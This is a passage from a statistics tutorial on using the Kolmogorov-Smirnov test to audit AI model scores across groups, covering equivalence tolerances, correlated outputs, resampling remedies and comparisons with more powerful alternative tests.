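
Failing an equivalence test does not prove that the groups differ by more than the tolerance. To show that they do, an auditor can test the null hypothesis D ≤ θ, as *Similarity of samples and trimming* (2012) describes. With 10,000 cases per group, a D̂ of 0.03 and a tolerance of 0.01, Underwood and Paillusson's range of 0.007 to 0.053 includes values above and below the tolerance, so the data are inconclusive.

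The same paper warns that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KS distance and still far apart in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set of scores. If a model gives group A only scores with an even third decimal and group B only odd ones, D can be tiny although the groups share no scores. An equivalence test on D therefore covers decisions that use a single cut-off, but it does not show that the two sets of scores are interchangeable in every use. Total variation would be a stricter standard, but Hore and Barber prove that, for continuous scores, a valid 95% upper limit on it that makes no assumptions about the distributions must equal 1 at least 95% of the time, even if the groups are identical. An auditor can still put a useful limit on D.

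### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance of 0.05 allows up to 500 more approvals in one group than in the other for every 10,000 applicants in each group. It is unrelated to the 5% significance level. A tolerance is defensible if the people responsible for the decision can explain why a difference of that size is acceptable.

Whether a tolerance of 0.05 satisfies the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the decision is, because the rule applies to the ratio of the selection rates. If an employer interviews 10% of one group, the tolerance allows a rate of 5% in the other, but the rule allows a gap of no more than 0.02.

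An organization can also measure differences it already accepts, such as those between two ordinary months of the same model's outputs. This shows how much the scores normally move, but not whether the movement is harmless. The samples should be large, because the upward bias of D̂ in small samples would inflate the tolerance.

In some fields, such as clinical trials, regulations can supply the tolerance. Where they don't, Liu and Gandy suggest calculating it from the sample, as the smallest value at which the test would have a chosen power, such as 80%, if the distributions were identical. For the KS distance and the upper limit based on Hore and Barber's argument, that value is about 0.03 with 10,000 cases per group but 0.32 with 100. An auditor with 100 cases per group could therefore declare two groups equivalent even if their selection rates differed by nearly 32 percentage points. Because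 the calculated value depends on what the sample can show, it is more useful for planning an audit than for choosing its tolerance.

With the tolerance fixed at 0.05, a model whose output distributions are identical across groups needs about 4,200 cases in each group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true distance is 0.03, that chance requires more than 13,000 per group. A group with fewer than 600 cases cannot pass, even if D̂ is zero, because its margin alone exceeds 0.05. An auditor can collect more cases from that group or report its result as undecided. Widening the tolerance for small groups would give them weaker protection only because they are small.

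## What happens when the observations are not independent?

The critical values, power figures and confidence limits in the previous sections all assume independent cases. Model outputs often violate this assumption, and the direction of the resulting error depends on which cases are dependent on each other.

| Where the outputs are positively correlated | Example | Effect on the ordinary KS test |
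|---|---|---|
| Along a sequence, within each sample | Successive scores from a live system | Too many false positives |
| Within clusters in each sample | Ten answers to each prompt, or several scans of each patient | Too many false positives |
| Between the two samples | Two model versions answering the same prompts | Too few false positives, and more missed differences |

Positively correlated values cluster together, so a sample covers less of the possible range and its empirical CDF tends to lie further from the true one. Frommert, Durrer and Michaud (2011) explain this in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for the CMB*, which is about testing maps of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. In their simulations of 100 values each, positive correlation between neighbours raised the one-sample KS statistic and negative correlation lowered it.

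Correlation between the samples has the opposite effect. If both samples contain the same easy and hard prompts, their empirical CDFs have errors in the same direction, and much of that error cancels when the test subtracts one CDF from the other.

### Several outputs from each prompt

Suppose an evaluator compares a language model's scores on questions in two dialects. Each dialect has its own 50 prompts, and the evaluator samples ten outputs per prompt, which gives 500 outputs per group. The usual 5% critical value for groups of this size is 0.086.

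At any cut-off t, the empirical CDF is an average of 500 ones and zeros, with a one for each score at or below t. Let ρ be the correlation between the ones and zeros of two outputs from the same prompt. The variance of the sum over a prompt's ten outputs includes ten variances and 90 covariances, since each output pairs with nine others. It is therefore 1 + 9ρ times what it would be for independent outputs. For clusters of size c, the factor is

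1 + (c − 1)ρ

Statisticians call it the design effect. The number of outputs divided by the design effect is the effective sample size.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective size of 500 outputs | Approximate false-positive rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 135 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 89% |

The rates in the last column are approximations based on the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1, the gap is √1.9, or 1.38, times as noisy as the test assumes. Dividing the 5% critical value of 1.358 by 1.38 gives 0.985, for which Smirnov's formula gives a rate of 29%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works through the same design effect of 1.9 and warns that it only approximates the variance.

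The approximation overestimates the false-positive rate if the analyst uses the correlation between the scores, because the ones and zeros are less correlated. A formula in Chicheportiche and Bouchaud (2011), *Goodness-of-fit tests with dependent observations*, implies that normally distributed scores with a correlation of ρ have ones and zeros with a correlation of (2/π) × arcsin ρ at the median. Score correlations of 0.1 and 0.5 become 0.064 and 0.33, and the estimated false-positive rates fall to about 19% and 75%, still far above 5%.

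#### How large the correlations are

Correlations this large are common in evaluations of language models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Repeated runs of one model on the same item are even more alike. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark.

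Clusters can also come from how a benchmark is written. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Answers to questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, which gave a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of about 130.

More outputs per prompt cannot make up for a shortage of prompts. As the number of outputs per prompt grows, the effective number per prompt approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, each prompt is worth at most two independent outputs, so 50 prompts are worth at most 100. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

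The design effect applies when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions beyond the prompts tested, such as about dialects in general. Outputs sampled separately for a fixed prompt are independent, so an evaluator who cares only about these 100 prompts does not need to account for chance variation in which prompts were chosen. However, a significant gap may then mean only that one set of prompts was harder.

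### Scores that arrive in sequence

Scores from a live system may resemble the ones just before them, for example because similar cases arrive together. The usual measure is the lag-1 autocorrelation, r, the correlation between each score and the next. Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, studied how autocorrelation affects the two-sample KS test using daily temperatures, which are also autocorrelated.

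Lanzante's simulations use a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), in which each value is a fraction of the last one plus fresh noise:

X_t = r × X_{t−1} + e_t

The noise terms e_t are independent and normally distributed. For each of 17 values of the autocorrelation r from 0 to 0.95, Lanzante generated 1,000 pairs of independent series from the same model, each series 20,000 values long, and recorded the rescaled KS statistic for each pair. The spread of these 1,000 statistics shows how large a gap chance alone produces at that r. When r was 0, the results matched the textbook ones.

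Lanzante compared the simulated critical values with two simpler approaches. One ignores the autocorrelation. The other puts an effective sample size into the ordinary formula:

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With r = 0.6, for example, this reduces 1,000 values to 250. The comparison used artificial series with r = 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and counted how often each approach disagreed with the simulated test at the 5% level.

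- Ignoring the autocorrelation gave modest errors when r was small. The errors rose to about 30% to 50% at values of r that Lanzante considers common in physical data such as daily temperatures, where r is about 0.6 to 0.7. These are all false positives, and they come on top of the 5% or so that the simulated test also produces.
- Using the effective sample size gave errors of about 5% to 10%. These were almost all false negatives, meaning that the simulated test found a significant difference and the corrected one did not.

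Lanzante compared real daily temperatures from Central Park in New York between adjacent 20-year periods. The error rates were about 25% for the test that ignored autocorrelation and 15% for the one that used the effective sample size. Monthly averages had almost no correlation from year to year, and the error rates were near zero.

The effective sample size overcorrects partly because the formula uses the correlation between the values, while the empirical CDF depends on the weaker correlation between the ones and zeros that record whether each value falls at or below a given point. At r = 0.6, putting the effective size into Smirnov's formula predicts a false-positive rate of about 75% for the uncorrected test, well above what Lanzante found. The corrected test comes closer to the simulated answer than the uncorrected test when p-values are below about 0.05 to 0.1, but for larger p-values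 the uncorrected test can be closer.

Lanzante therefore recommends the simulated critical values, which the paper supplies as fitted curves, with simpler look-up tables as a second choice. If the two samples have different autocorrelations, the user averages the two values. This assumes that an AR(1) model describes the data reasonably well. Lanzante warns that AR(1) does not suit roughly periodic phenomena such as El Niño, and it may not suit a model's scores either if the mix of cases follows a weekly cycle. In that case the analyst has to run simulations suited to the data.

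#### Why no single correction works

Chicheportiche and Bouchaud worked out the theory for the one-sample KS test. For N dependent observations, the variance of the empirical CDF at t is

F(t)(1 − F(t))/N × (1 + Ψ(t))

where Ψ(t) adds up the correlations between the ones and zeros at every time lag. The effective number of observations is therefore N/(1 + Ψ(t)), which can differ from one cut-off to another. For independent data, one table of critical values works for every continuous distribution, a property that statisticians call distribution-free. With dependent data the property fails, because the critical values depend on the whole pattern of dependence. The same applies to the two-sample test, since its gap combines the errors of two empirical CDFs.

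The formula also shows that a lag-1 autocorrelation near zero does not guarantee independence. Daily stock returns have little correlation with the previous day's, but volatile days tend to follow volatile days. Chicheportiche and Bouchaud simulated 350 series of 2,500 values with this pattern. The textbook p-values were much too small, while p-values from a null distribution simulated with the right dependence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. If a model's scores become more extreme during some weeks, the textbook p-values could be too small for the same reason.

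Their method works only if the dependence fades well within the length of the sample. They estimated that the dependence in the volatility of 376 US stocks lasted 1,467 trading days, but they had only 1,256 days of data.

### Does dependence only cost power?

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, used the two-sample KS test to compare token entropy in correct and hallucinated (false) answers. Token entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about each next token (a word or part of a word). For each of 80 combinations of model and question set, they pooled the entropies of all tokens in each group of answers. The test found a significant difference in 72 of the 80, with a median KS distance of 0.100.

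Villani and colleagues check the independence assumption on 18,705 answers in an appendix. The median lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.061, and 15.8% of answers had an autocorrelation above 0.3 in absolute value. They conclude that the test "remains valid for Type-I error control" (control of false positives) because it is distribution-free, and that it loses only a little power.

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is distribution-free only if the observations are independent. Dependence produces extra false positives unless the analyst corrects the critical value, and after the correction it reduces power. The appendix uses the same effective-size formula as Lanzante. At an autocorrelation of 0.3, the formula leaves 54% of the sample, and a test that still uses the full sample size has a false-positive rate of roughly 27% at a nominal 5%. The estimate falls to about 19% after allowing for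 the weaker correlation between the ones and zeros that record whether each observation is below a threshold.

At the median autocorrelation of 0.061, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 8%, so serial dependence alone would do little harm in most answers. But pooling tokens from many answers also creates clusters, because all the tokens in an answer may have higher entropy if the question is hard for the model. An autocorrelation measured around each answer's own mean does not include this effect. With 50 tokens per answer and a correlation of 0.05 between tokens in the same answer, the design effect would be 3.45 and the false-positive rate about 66%.

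Villani and colleagues also report that the test found no difference when they compared correct answers with each other. If they drew both samples of tokens at random from the same pool, that check could not reveal clustering, because both samples would contain tokens from the same answers. Splitting the answers into two halves and comparing all the tokens in each would be a better check.

It is hard to tell how many of the 72 results would remain significant after a correction for dependence. At the median hallucination rate of 27%, 365 of 500 answers are correct and 135 are false. In the extreme case where each answer counts as only one observation, the critical value would be 0.137, above the median distance of 0.100. The true critical value is probably much lower, so the larger differences are likely to be real, but the smaller ones are in doubt. The paper's main result, which concerns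 how well a different score ranks false answers above correct ones, does not depend on this test.

### When both models answer the same prompts

Evaluators often give two models the same prompts. Suppose each model produces c outputs per prompt. Let ρ be the correlation between two outputs from the same model to one prompt, as before, and κ the correlation between outputs from different models to one prompt. If the two models have the same overall distribution of scores, the variance of the gap is

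1 + (c − 1)ρ − cκ

times what the ordinary test assumes. The table uses ten outputs per prompt and ρ = 0.5.

| κ | Variance factor | Approximate false-positive rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 89% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

If the two models are identical, κ equals ρ and the factor is 1 − ρ, so the test is too cautious. If different prompts are hard for each model, κ is smaller, and the clusters can again produce too many false positives even though both models answered the same prompts.

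With one output per prompt, the factor is 1 − κ, so positive correlation within pairs always makes the test too conservative. A correlation between 0.4 and 0.5 would be enough to explain the 0.2% false-positive rate of Zhu and colleagues' KS baseline.

When two models are scored on the same prompts, the ordinary KS test can be too cautious and miss real differences. Suppose an old model's scores on 200 prompts are evenly spaced from 0.004 to 0.8, and an update raises every score by 0.08. The KS statistic is 0.1, because 20 of the 200 old scores fall within any interval of length 0.08 in that range. The ordinary p-value is 0.27. Randomly swapping the two scores for each prompt gives a p-value of about 0.0002, because a gap of 0.1 would occur only if 20 prompts with neighbouring scores were all swapped or all left alone.

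*Who Gets Named* gave several models the same prompts and noted that a design effect would correct comparisons between them in the wrong direction, so it instead shuffled the outcomes within each prompt 20,000 times. Pairing may not remove all the dependence, though. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighbouring ranks on a benchmark of 14 subjects and found a median correlation of 0.001 between their differences on questions in the same subject. But each subject had about 859 questions, so even this correlation gives a design effect of 1.86.

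### Remedies

All the remedies start by identifying the independent units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups 195 prompt identifiers into 75 distinct prompts and treats each prompt, not each output, as the unit for most of its analyses. The right unit may be larger than a prompt, such as a hospital whose patients share a scanner.

#### Using one value per cluster

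The simplest method is to reduce each prompt or patient to one number and run the ordinary test on those numbers. This requires only that the prompts or patients are independent of one another. In *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, each model answered 225 short scenarios repeatedly. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so the benchmark uses one proportion per scenario. The smaller sample reduces power, and detecting an effect of 0.03 would typically take about 1,000 scenarios.

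When each prompt's outputs are reduced to one number, the choice of number affects what the KS test compares. Averages can hide a difference in the outputs. If one model always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, their averages over many outputs per prompt will be nearly the same. Choosing one output at random from each prompt preserves the distribution but discards the other outputs. In the dialect example, this leaves 50 outputs per group, and the smallest significant gap rises from 0.086 to 0.28.

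#### Shuffling whole clusters

An analyst can keep all the outputs by using a permutation test that shuffles the group labels among clusters instead of single outputs. All ten outputs from a prompt then get the same label, and the number of clusters in each group stays the same. The p-value is again the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a KS statistic at least as large as the observed one. This test suits comparisons where each group has its own prompts, patients or sites.

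Shuffling single outputs would break up the clusters and make the gaps expected by chance look smaller than they are. Shuffling whole clusters assumes that clusters are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, whole clusters follow the same distribution in both groups, which is a stronger condition than equal CDFs. If outputs to one prompt are more alike in group A than in group B, the clusters are not interchangeable even when the CDFs match. The false-positive rate can then be wrong, especially if the groups have different numbers of clusters.

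Equivalence tests need a similar change. Hore and Barber's argument still gives an upper limit for D if the clusters are the same size and the analyst counts clusters instead of outputs. With 25,000 outputs per group and a KS statistic of 0.03, the limit was 0.041. If those outputs come from 2,500 prompts per group, the limit rises to about 0.065, so the model no longer passes at a tolerance of 0.05.

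#### Swapping labels within pairs

If both models answered the same prompts, the analyst tosses a coin for each prompt and swaps the two models' outputs if it lands heads. The rest of the procedure is the same as for clusters. The prompts must be independent of one another, and under the null hypothesis, swapping the two outputs for a prompt must not change their joint distribution.

With several outputs per prompt, the permutation test has two versions. Shuffling all 20 outputs within a prompt assumes that both models have the same output distribution for that prompt, which suits a customer checking whether a provider serves the advertised model. Swapping the two sets of ten as blocks allows the models to differ on individual prompts, as long as neither systematically scores higher or spreads its scores more widely. This is safer when the question is only whether the overall distributions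 match.

#### Resampling blocks of a sequence

A time series has no natural clusters, but an analyst can cut it into blocks of consecutive scores. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Chandy, Schifano and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method for the one-sample test. The researchers point out that serial dependence is often overlooked when using KS tests. The following steps adapt their resampling to two separate time windows.

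1. Choose a block length. A common choice is the cube root of the number of scores, or 10 for a window of 1,000.
2. Join the end of each window to its beginning, so that blocks can start anywhere.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until each resampled window has its original length.
4. Compute how far each resampled CDF lies from the window's own empirical CDF, subtract one window's deviations from the other's, and record the largest absolute value. This removes the observed difference and leaves the noise.
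5. Repeat about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions that reach the observed KS statistic.

Chandy and colleagues assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its behaviour does not change over time, and that scores far apart are nearly independent. The blocks must be long enough to preserve the dependence. With r = 0.3, the correlation has almost vanished after ten steps, but with r = 0.9 it is still 0.35, so a block of ten would be too short. Longer blocks also leave fewer blocks to draw from. The method does not correct for the separate problem of repeated testing, which arises when monitoring tests every new window.

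#### Simulating from a fitted model

If the series is too short to cut into blocks, an analyst can assume a model of the dependence, as Lanzante did.

1. Convert each window's scores to normal scores, the values that a normal distribution would have at the same ranks, and estimate r.
2. Generate two independent series with that r and the original lengths.
3. Compute the KS statistic between them.
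4. Repeat thousands of times and find the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

The conversion in the first step works because the KS statistic depends only on the order of the scores, although ties need separate treatment. The p-value's accuracy depends on how well the model describes the dependence. If the real dependence lasts longer than the model allows, the test will still produce too many false positives.

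When the correlations are known, as they are for the cosmic microwave background, Frommert and colleagues instead transform the data to remove them and run the ordinary one-sample test on the result. The method requires normally distributed data, and very strong correlations cause numerical errors.

#### When there are too few clusters

With few clusters, a permutation test cannot give a significant result because there are too few ways to assign clusters to groups. When the groups have equal numbers of clusters, swapping the group labels leaves the statistic unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is two divided by the number of possible assignments.

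| Clusters per group, or shared prompts | Smallest p-value when shuffling clusters | Smallest p-value when swapping within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

A comparison of three hospitals with three others cannot reach the 5% level, even with a million scans from each hospital. To reach it, a comparison of one new hospital with several old ones needs at least 19 old ones. The other methods have no such obvious limit, but they become unreliable with few blocks or clusters. Five blocks per window are too few for a block bootstrap to estimate the noise, and an estimate of ρ from a handful of clusters can be far off.

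If each group has only one hospital, the scans can show that the two hospitals' scores differ, but not that the difference extends to other hospitals of the same kind. Comparing one week before a software update with one week after it has the same limit, because anything else that changed between those weeks affects every score from one week and none from the other.

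## Which differences does the KS test miss, and which tests find them?

Even with many independent cases, the KS test detects some differences between groups far more easily than others. It is most sensitive near the middle of the score distribution and less sensitive at the ends, and it has trouble detecting differences when the two CDFs cross several times. Other tests have different weaknesses, so an analyst has to choose a test that suits the difference that matters.

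### Why the test is strongest in the middle

By the earlier variance formula, if both groups have a true share p of their scores at or below t, the measured gap there has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)) × √((m + n)/(mn))

The first factor is 0.5 at the median but 0.1 at the 99th percentile, so chance gaps are five times as large at the median. The KS test uses one critical value everywhere, which must be high enough for the middle of the distribution, where chance gaps are largest. The table shows the effect with 1,000 cases per group, for which the critical value is 0.061.

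| Position in the distribution | Standard deviation of the gap | Critical value in standard deviations | Significant gap if tested at that point alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.022 | 2.7 | 0.044 |
| 75th percentile | 0.019 | 3.1 | 0.038 |
| 90th percentile | 0.013 | 4.5 | 0.026 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 6.2 | 0.019 |
| 99th percentile | 0.004 | 13.6 | 0.009 |

*Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (2016) measures this unevenness for the one-sample test by calculating the chance of a false alarm at each point. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, that chance is highest at the median, at about 0.7%, and falls to zero at the extremes.

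*Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (2017) gives an example in which five of 20 observations lie above the highest value that the hypothesized distribution allows, yet the one-sample KS test does not reject that distribution, even at a lenient 10% level. The gap between the empirical and hypothesized CDFs is only 5/20, or 0.25, just below the critical value.

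#### A difference in the top 1% of scores

Suppose a bank's fraud model gives payments from two groups of customers the same distribution of scores up to the 99th percentile. In the top 1%, group A's scores lie between 0.90 and 0.95 and group B's between 0.95 and 1. The bank blocks every payment that scores above 0.95, so it blocks 1% of group B's payments and none of group A's.

At 0.95, the CDF is 1 for group A and 0.99 for group B. The gap of 0.01 is the largest that any change confined to the top 1% of scores can produce. With n cases in each group, it equals the critical value when

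1.358 × √(2/n) = 0.01

which gives an n of about 37,000. At that size the KS test would still miss the difference about half the time, and an 80% chance of finding it takes about 40,000 cases per group. If the auditor had planned to compare the groups' rates at 0.95, Fisher's exact test would have needed only about 800.

Fraud filters, urgent medical referrals and safety monitors often act only on rare high scores, so the KS test can miss the one difference that affects people. More data does not fully solve the problem, because D is only 0.01 for the bank's model. With enough cases, the model would pass an equivalence test at a tolerance of 0.05.

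When the groups differ in size, the KS test can be less likely to detect some real differences than to raise a false alarm. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) gives an example in which the test's power is 4.5% at a 5% threshold.

### Other ways to combine the gaps

Several tests use the same two empirical CDFs as the KS test but don't summarize the difference by the largest gap alone. In the formulas below, N = m + n is the total number of cases, z₁ to z_N are the pooled scores in order, and dᵢ = F̂(zᵢ) − Ĝ(zᵢ) is the signed gap at zᵢ. The formulas assume no ties. A permutation test can supply the p-value for any of these tests.

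**Kuiper's test** adds the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other:

V = max dᵢ − min dᵢ

V is the largest difference between the groups in the share of cases that fall within any single band of scores, which is what matters to the lender who sends middling scores to a human reviewer. In the earlier example where group B's scores were more spread out, the CDFs were 1/3 apart in each direction, so V is 2/3. By the large-sample formulas, Kuiper's critical value falls to 2/3 at about 14 cases per group, while the KS critical value falls to 1/3 at about 33. If one group scores higher throughout, there is no gap in the other direction to add, and Kuiper's higher critical value (1.747 instead of 1.358, before scaling for sample size) makes it less powerful than KS.

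**The Cramér-von Mises test** adds up the squared gaps at all the scores:

W² = (mn/N²) × Σ dᵢ²

A moderate gap that persists over a wide range of scores can therefore count for more than a larger gap at one point.

**The Anderson-Darling test** divides each squared gap by a quantity proportional to its variance:

A² = mn × Σ dᵢ² / (i(N − i)), summed from i = 1 to N − 1

Dividing by i(N − i) gives the tails more weight because the product is smallest at the ends. Anderson-Darling still adds up terms from the whole range, though, and the top 1% of scores supplies only 1% of them. In the bank example, it would also need tens of thousands of cases per group. An analyst who cares only about high scores can divide by N − i alone, as *Body and Tail* (2018) does in a one-sample setting to find where a distribution's upper tail begins.

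**The weighted KS test** keeps the maximum but divides each gap by its standard deviation, apart from a constant:

max |dᵢ| / √(Ĥ(1 − Ĥ))

where Ĥ is the empirical CDF of the pooled scores. *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (2013) traces this weighting to Anderson and Darling's 1952 paper. The bank's difference would reach significance with a little over 1,000 cases per group. The price is lower sensitivity in the middle, because the many small, noisy comparisons at the ends push up the critical value. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* finds the weighted version overly sensitive in the tails. According to *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2012), the largest value that chance can explain also keeps growing, very slowly, with the sample size.

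**Zhang's tests** treat every score as a possible cut-off and ask how much better two separate rates explain the data than one shared rate. At the i-th score, with t = (i − ½)/N as the shared rate, the answer is the likelihood ratio

m[F̂ log(F̂/t) + (1 − F̂) log((1 − F̂)/(1 − t))] + n[Ĝ log(Ĝ/t) + (1 − Ĝ) log((1 − Ĝ)/(1 − t))]

The version called ZK takes the largest of these values. ZA in effect adds them up after dividing each by (i − ½)(N − i + ½), which emphasizes the ends even more than Anderson-Darling does. ZC uses a related formula based on each case's rank. In the two-sample versions of ZA and ZC, small values are evidence of a difference.

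### Tests that do not compare the CDFs point by point

The Mann-Whitney test, also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, uses the share of all pairs, one case from each group, in which the group B case has the higher score:

U/(mn) = (number of pairs in which B outscores A) / (mn)

In the ten-score example, B outscores A in 20 of 25 pairs (0.8). The exact Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.15, compared with 0.36 for the KS test, because the Mann-Whitney test uses every pair to assess whether B tends to score higher.

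*A rank-based Cramér-von-Mises-type test for two samples* (Curry, Dang and Sang, 2018) compares KS with the Mann-Whitney and Mood tests in 10,000 simulations per setting, with 50 cases in each group. When the groups' normal distributions were half a standard deviation apart, Mann-Whitney detected the difference 68% of the time and KS 53%. KS did better on the Pareto distribution, which starts abruptly at a minimum value and has a long upper tail. Raising one group's minimum from 2 to 2.5 left it with no scores in a range that held 36% of the other group's, and KS detected this local gap 96% of the time, compared with 89% for Mann-Whitney. When one normal distribution had twice the standard deviation of the other, KS detected the difference only 37% of the time, while Mood's test, which is designed for differences in spread, detected it 98% of the time.

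The Epps-Singleton test compares averages of waves. For each group, it computes the average of cos(t × score) and sin(t × score) at two values of t, 0.4/s and 0.8/s, where s is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the pooled scores. If one group's scores cluster where a wave is high, its average will be higher. The test combines the four differences between the groups, δ, into

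W = N × δᵀ Ω⁻¹ δ

where Ω is an estimate of their variances and covariances, scaled by N. In large samples, W is usually significant at the 5% level above 9.49, the critical value of a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom.

The Epps-Singleton test compares the groups' characteristic functions at only two values of t, so it can miss some differences however large the sample. It also uses the scores themselves, not just their order, so unlike KS it can give different answers for probabilities and log-odds.

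The HHG test (Heller, Heller and co-authors) cuts the range of scores into cells and compares how many cases from each group fall into each cell. It averages this comparison over all the ways to cut the range into two cells, then does the same for three cells, and so on up to ten. This helps it find differences that occur in several parts of the range.

Another approach is to smooth the comparison. *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2019) reports that some smoothed version of the KS test had more power than the original in each general setting it tested. But when the two distributions differed sharply in one small region, the smoothed versions did poorly and the original KS test beat all the commonly used alternatives.

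### A comparison on 100 problems

Rolke (2026), in *Power Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data*, compared 14 two-sample tests on continuous data. For each of 20 starting distributions, Rolke built four alternatives, each differing from it in only one of four properties: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) or the kurtosis (roughly, how heavy its tails are). In another 20 comparisons, the distributions differ in several ways at once, which brings the total to 100. Each sample has 500 observations, and Rolke set the size of each difference so that the best test would find it about 80% of the time.

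The table gives the average power of seven of the tests, in percent. The last row covers the same 100 problems after Rolke sorted the data into 50 bins.

| Difference between the groups | KS | Cramér-von Mises | Kuiper | Anderson-Darling | HHG | Epps-Singleton | Zhang's ZC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 52 | 58 | 35 | 68 | 69 | 64 | 78 |
| Variance only | 17 | 18 | 40 | 34 | 51 | 62 | 80 |
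| Skewness only | 28 | 25 | 61 | 36 | 72 | 75 | 69 |
| Kurtosis only | 19 | 15 | 44 | 24 | 57 | 67 | 72 |
| Several at once | 41 | 43 | 56 | 53 | 65 | 68 | 66 |
| All 100, continuous | 31 | 32 | 47 | 43 | 63 | 67 | 73 |
| All 100, in 50 bins | 46 | 47 | 62 | 68 | 83 | 83 | not available |

On continuous data, KS had the lowest average power of all 14 tests. It reached at least 90% of the best test's power in only 3 of the 100 problems, while ZC and ZA each did so in 67. When two distributions have the same mean, variance and skewness but differ in kurtosis, their CDFs must cross at least three times. This splits the difference into several small gaps, and KS uses only the largest, so its power is low.

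No test did well in every case. In a one-sample example from the same study, some of the data formed a narrow bump in the middle of an otherwise flat distribution. ZC detected the bump 18% of the time, compared with 44% for KS and 81% for Kuiper. ZC did poorly because it emphasizes the tails, which a bump in the middle barely changes.

Zhang's tests depend on ranks and work poorly on tied data. The only one with a version for binned data, ZA, averaged 28%, the lowest of the ten tests in that part of the study. Epps-Singleton and HHG did far better than the rest, at 83% each. Fifty bins are much finer than a 1-to-5 rating scale, so these results apply better to rounded probabilities than to ratings.

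The rankings barely changed when Rolke varied the significance threshold and the sample size, but they depend on the choice of problems. Rolke, who also wrote the software, acknowledges that other kinds of difference could favour other tests. Matching three properties exactly makes the problems hard for KS. A model update that raises most scores would produce a difference more like those in the "mean only" row, where KS had 52% power.

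### Weighted cases and more than two groups

Sometimes the cases in a comparison should not all count equally. An auditor might weight the cases in one group so that their ages match the other group's, for example, in order to compare scores among similar people. The weighted empirical CDF is the total weight of the cases at or below t divided by the total weight of the group, and a weighted KS statistic is the largest gap between two such curves. (The weights here belong to cases, not to positions in the distribution as in the weighted KS test above.)

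Linden (2026), in *Weighted Extensions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Cramér–von Mises, and Anderson–Darling Tests*, adapted all three tests to weighted cases in order to check whether treatment groups in medical studies are comparable. The p-value comes from shuffling the group labels while each case keeps its score and weight.

A second paper covers any number of groups: Linden (2026), in *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests ...*. Its KS statistic compares each group with the pooled data:

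T = sup Σ nⱼ (F̂ⱼ(t) − Ĥ(t))²

where the sum runs over the groups, nⱼ is the size of group j (or its total weight) and Ĥ is the pooled CDF. For two groups without weights, T equals D̂² × mn/(m + n), so it gives the same p-value as the ordinary KS statistic.

Linden simulated normally distributed data in which one group differed from the rest in one of three ways. A central difference moved scores around the 25th and 75th percentiles. A tail difference moved scores around the 5th and 95th percentiles by up to five standard deviations. A diffuse difference raised every score by a tenth of a standard deviation. Random weights reduced the effective sample size to about 60% of the number of cases. Each entry in the table is the power in percent, from 2,000 simulated data sets, each with 4,000 cases in total.

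| Difference | Number of groups | KS | Anderson-Darling | Cramér-von Mises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 2 | 99.6 | 91.2 | 82.8 |
| Central | 3 | 98.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 |
| Tail | 2 | 13.7 | 91.4 | 7.2 |
| Tail | 3 | 6.4 | 61.8 | 6.9 |
| Diffuse | 2 | 53.6 | 64.8 | 61.8 |
| Diffuse | 3 | 44.4 | 53.1 | 51.0 |

KS was the best test for the central difference. For the tail difference with three groups, KS had 6.4% power, barely above the 5% false-positive rate, while Anderson-Darling had 61.8%. The tail change affected only about 4% of the scores at each end, so it could separate the cumulative distributions by at most about 0.04. That is less than the KS critical value of about 0.057 for two groups with these weights.

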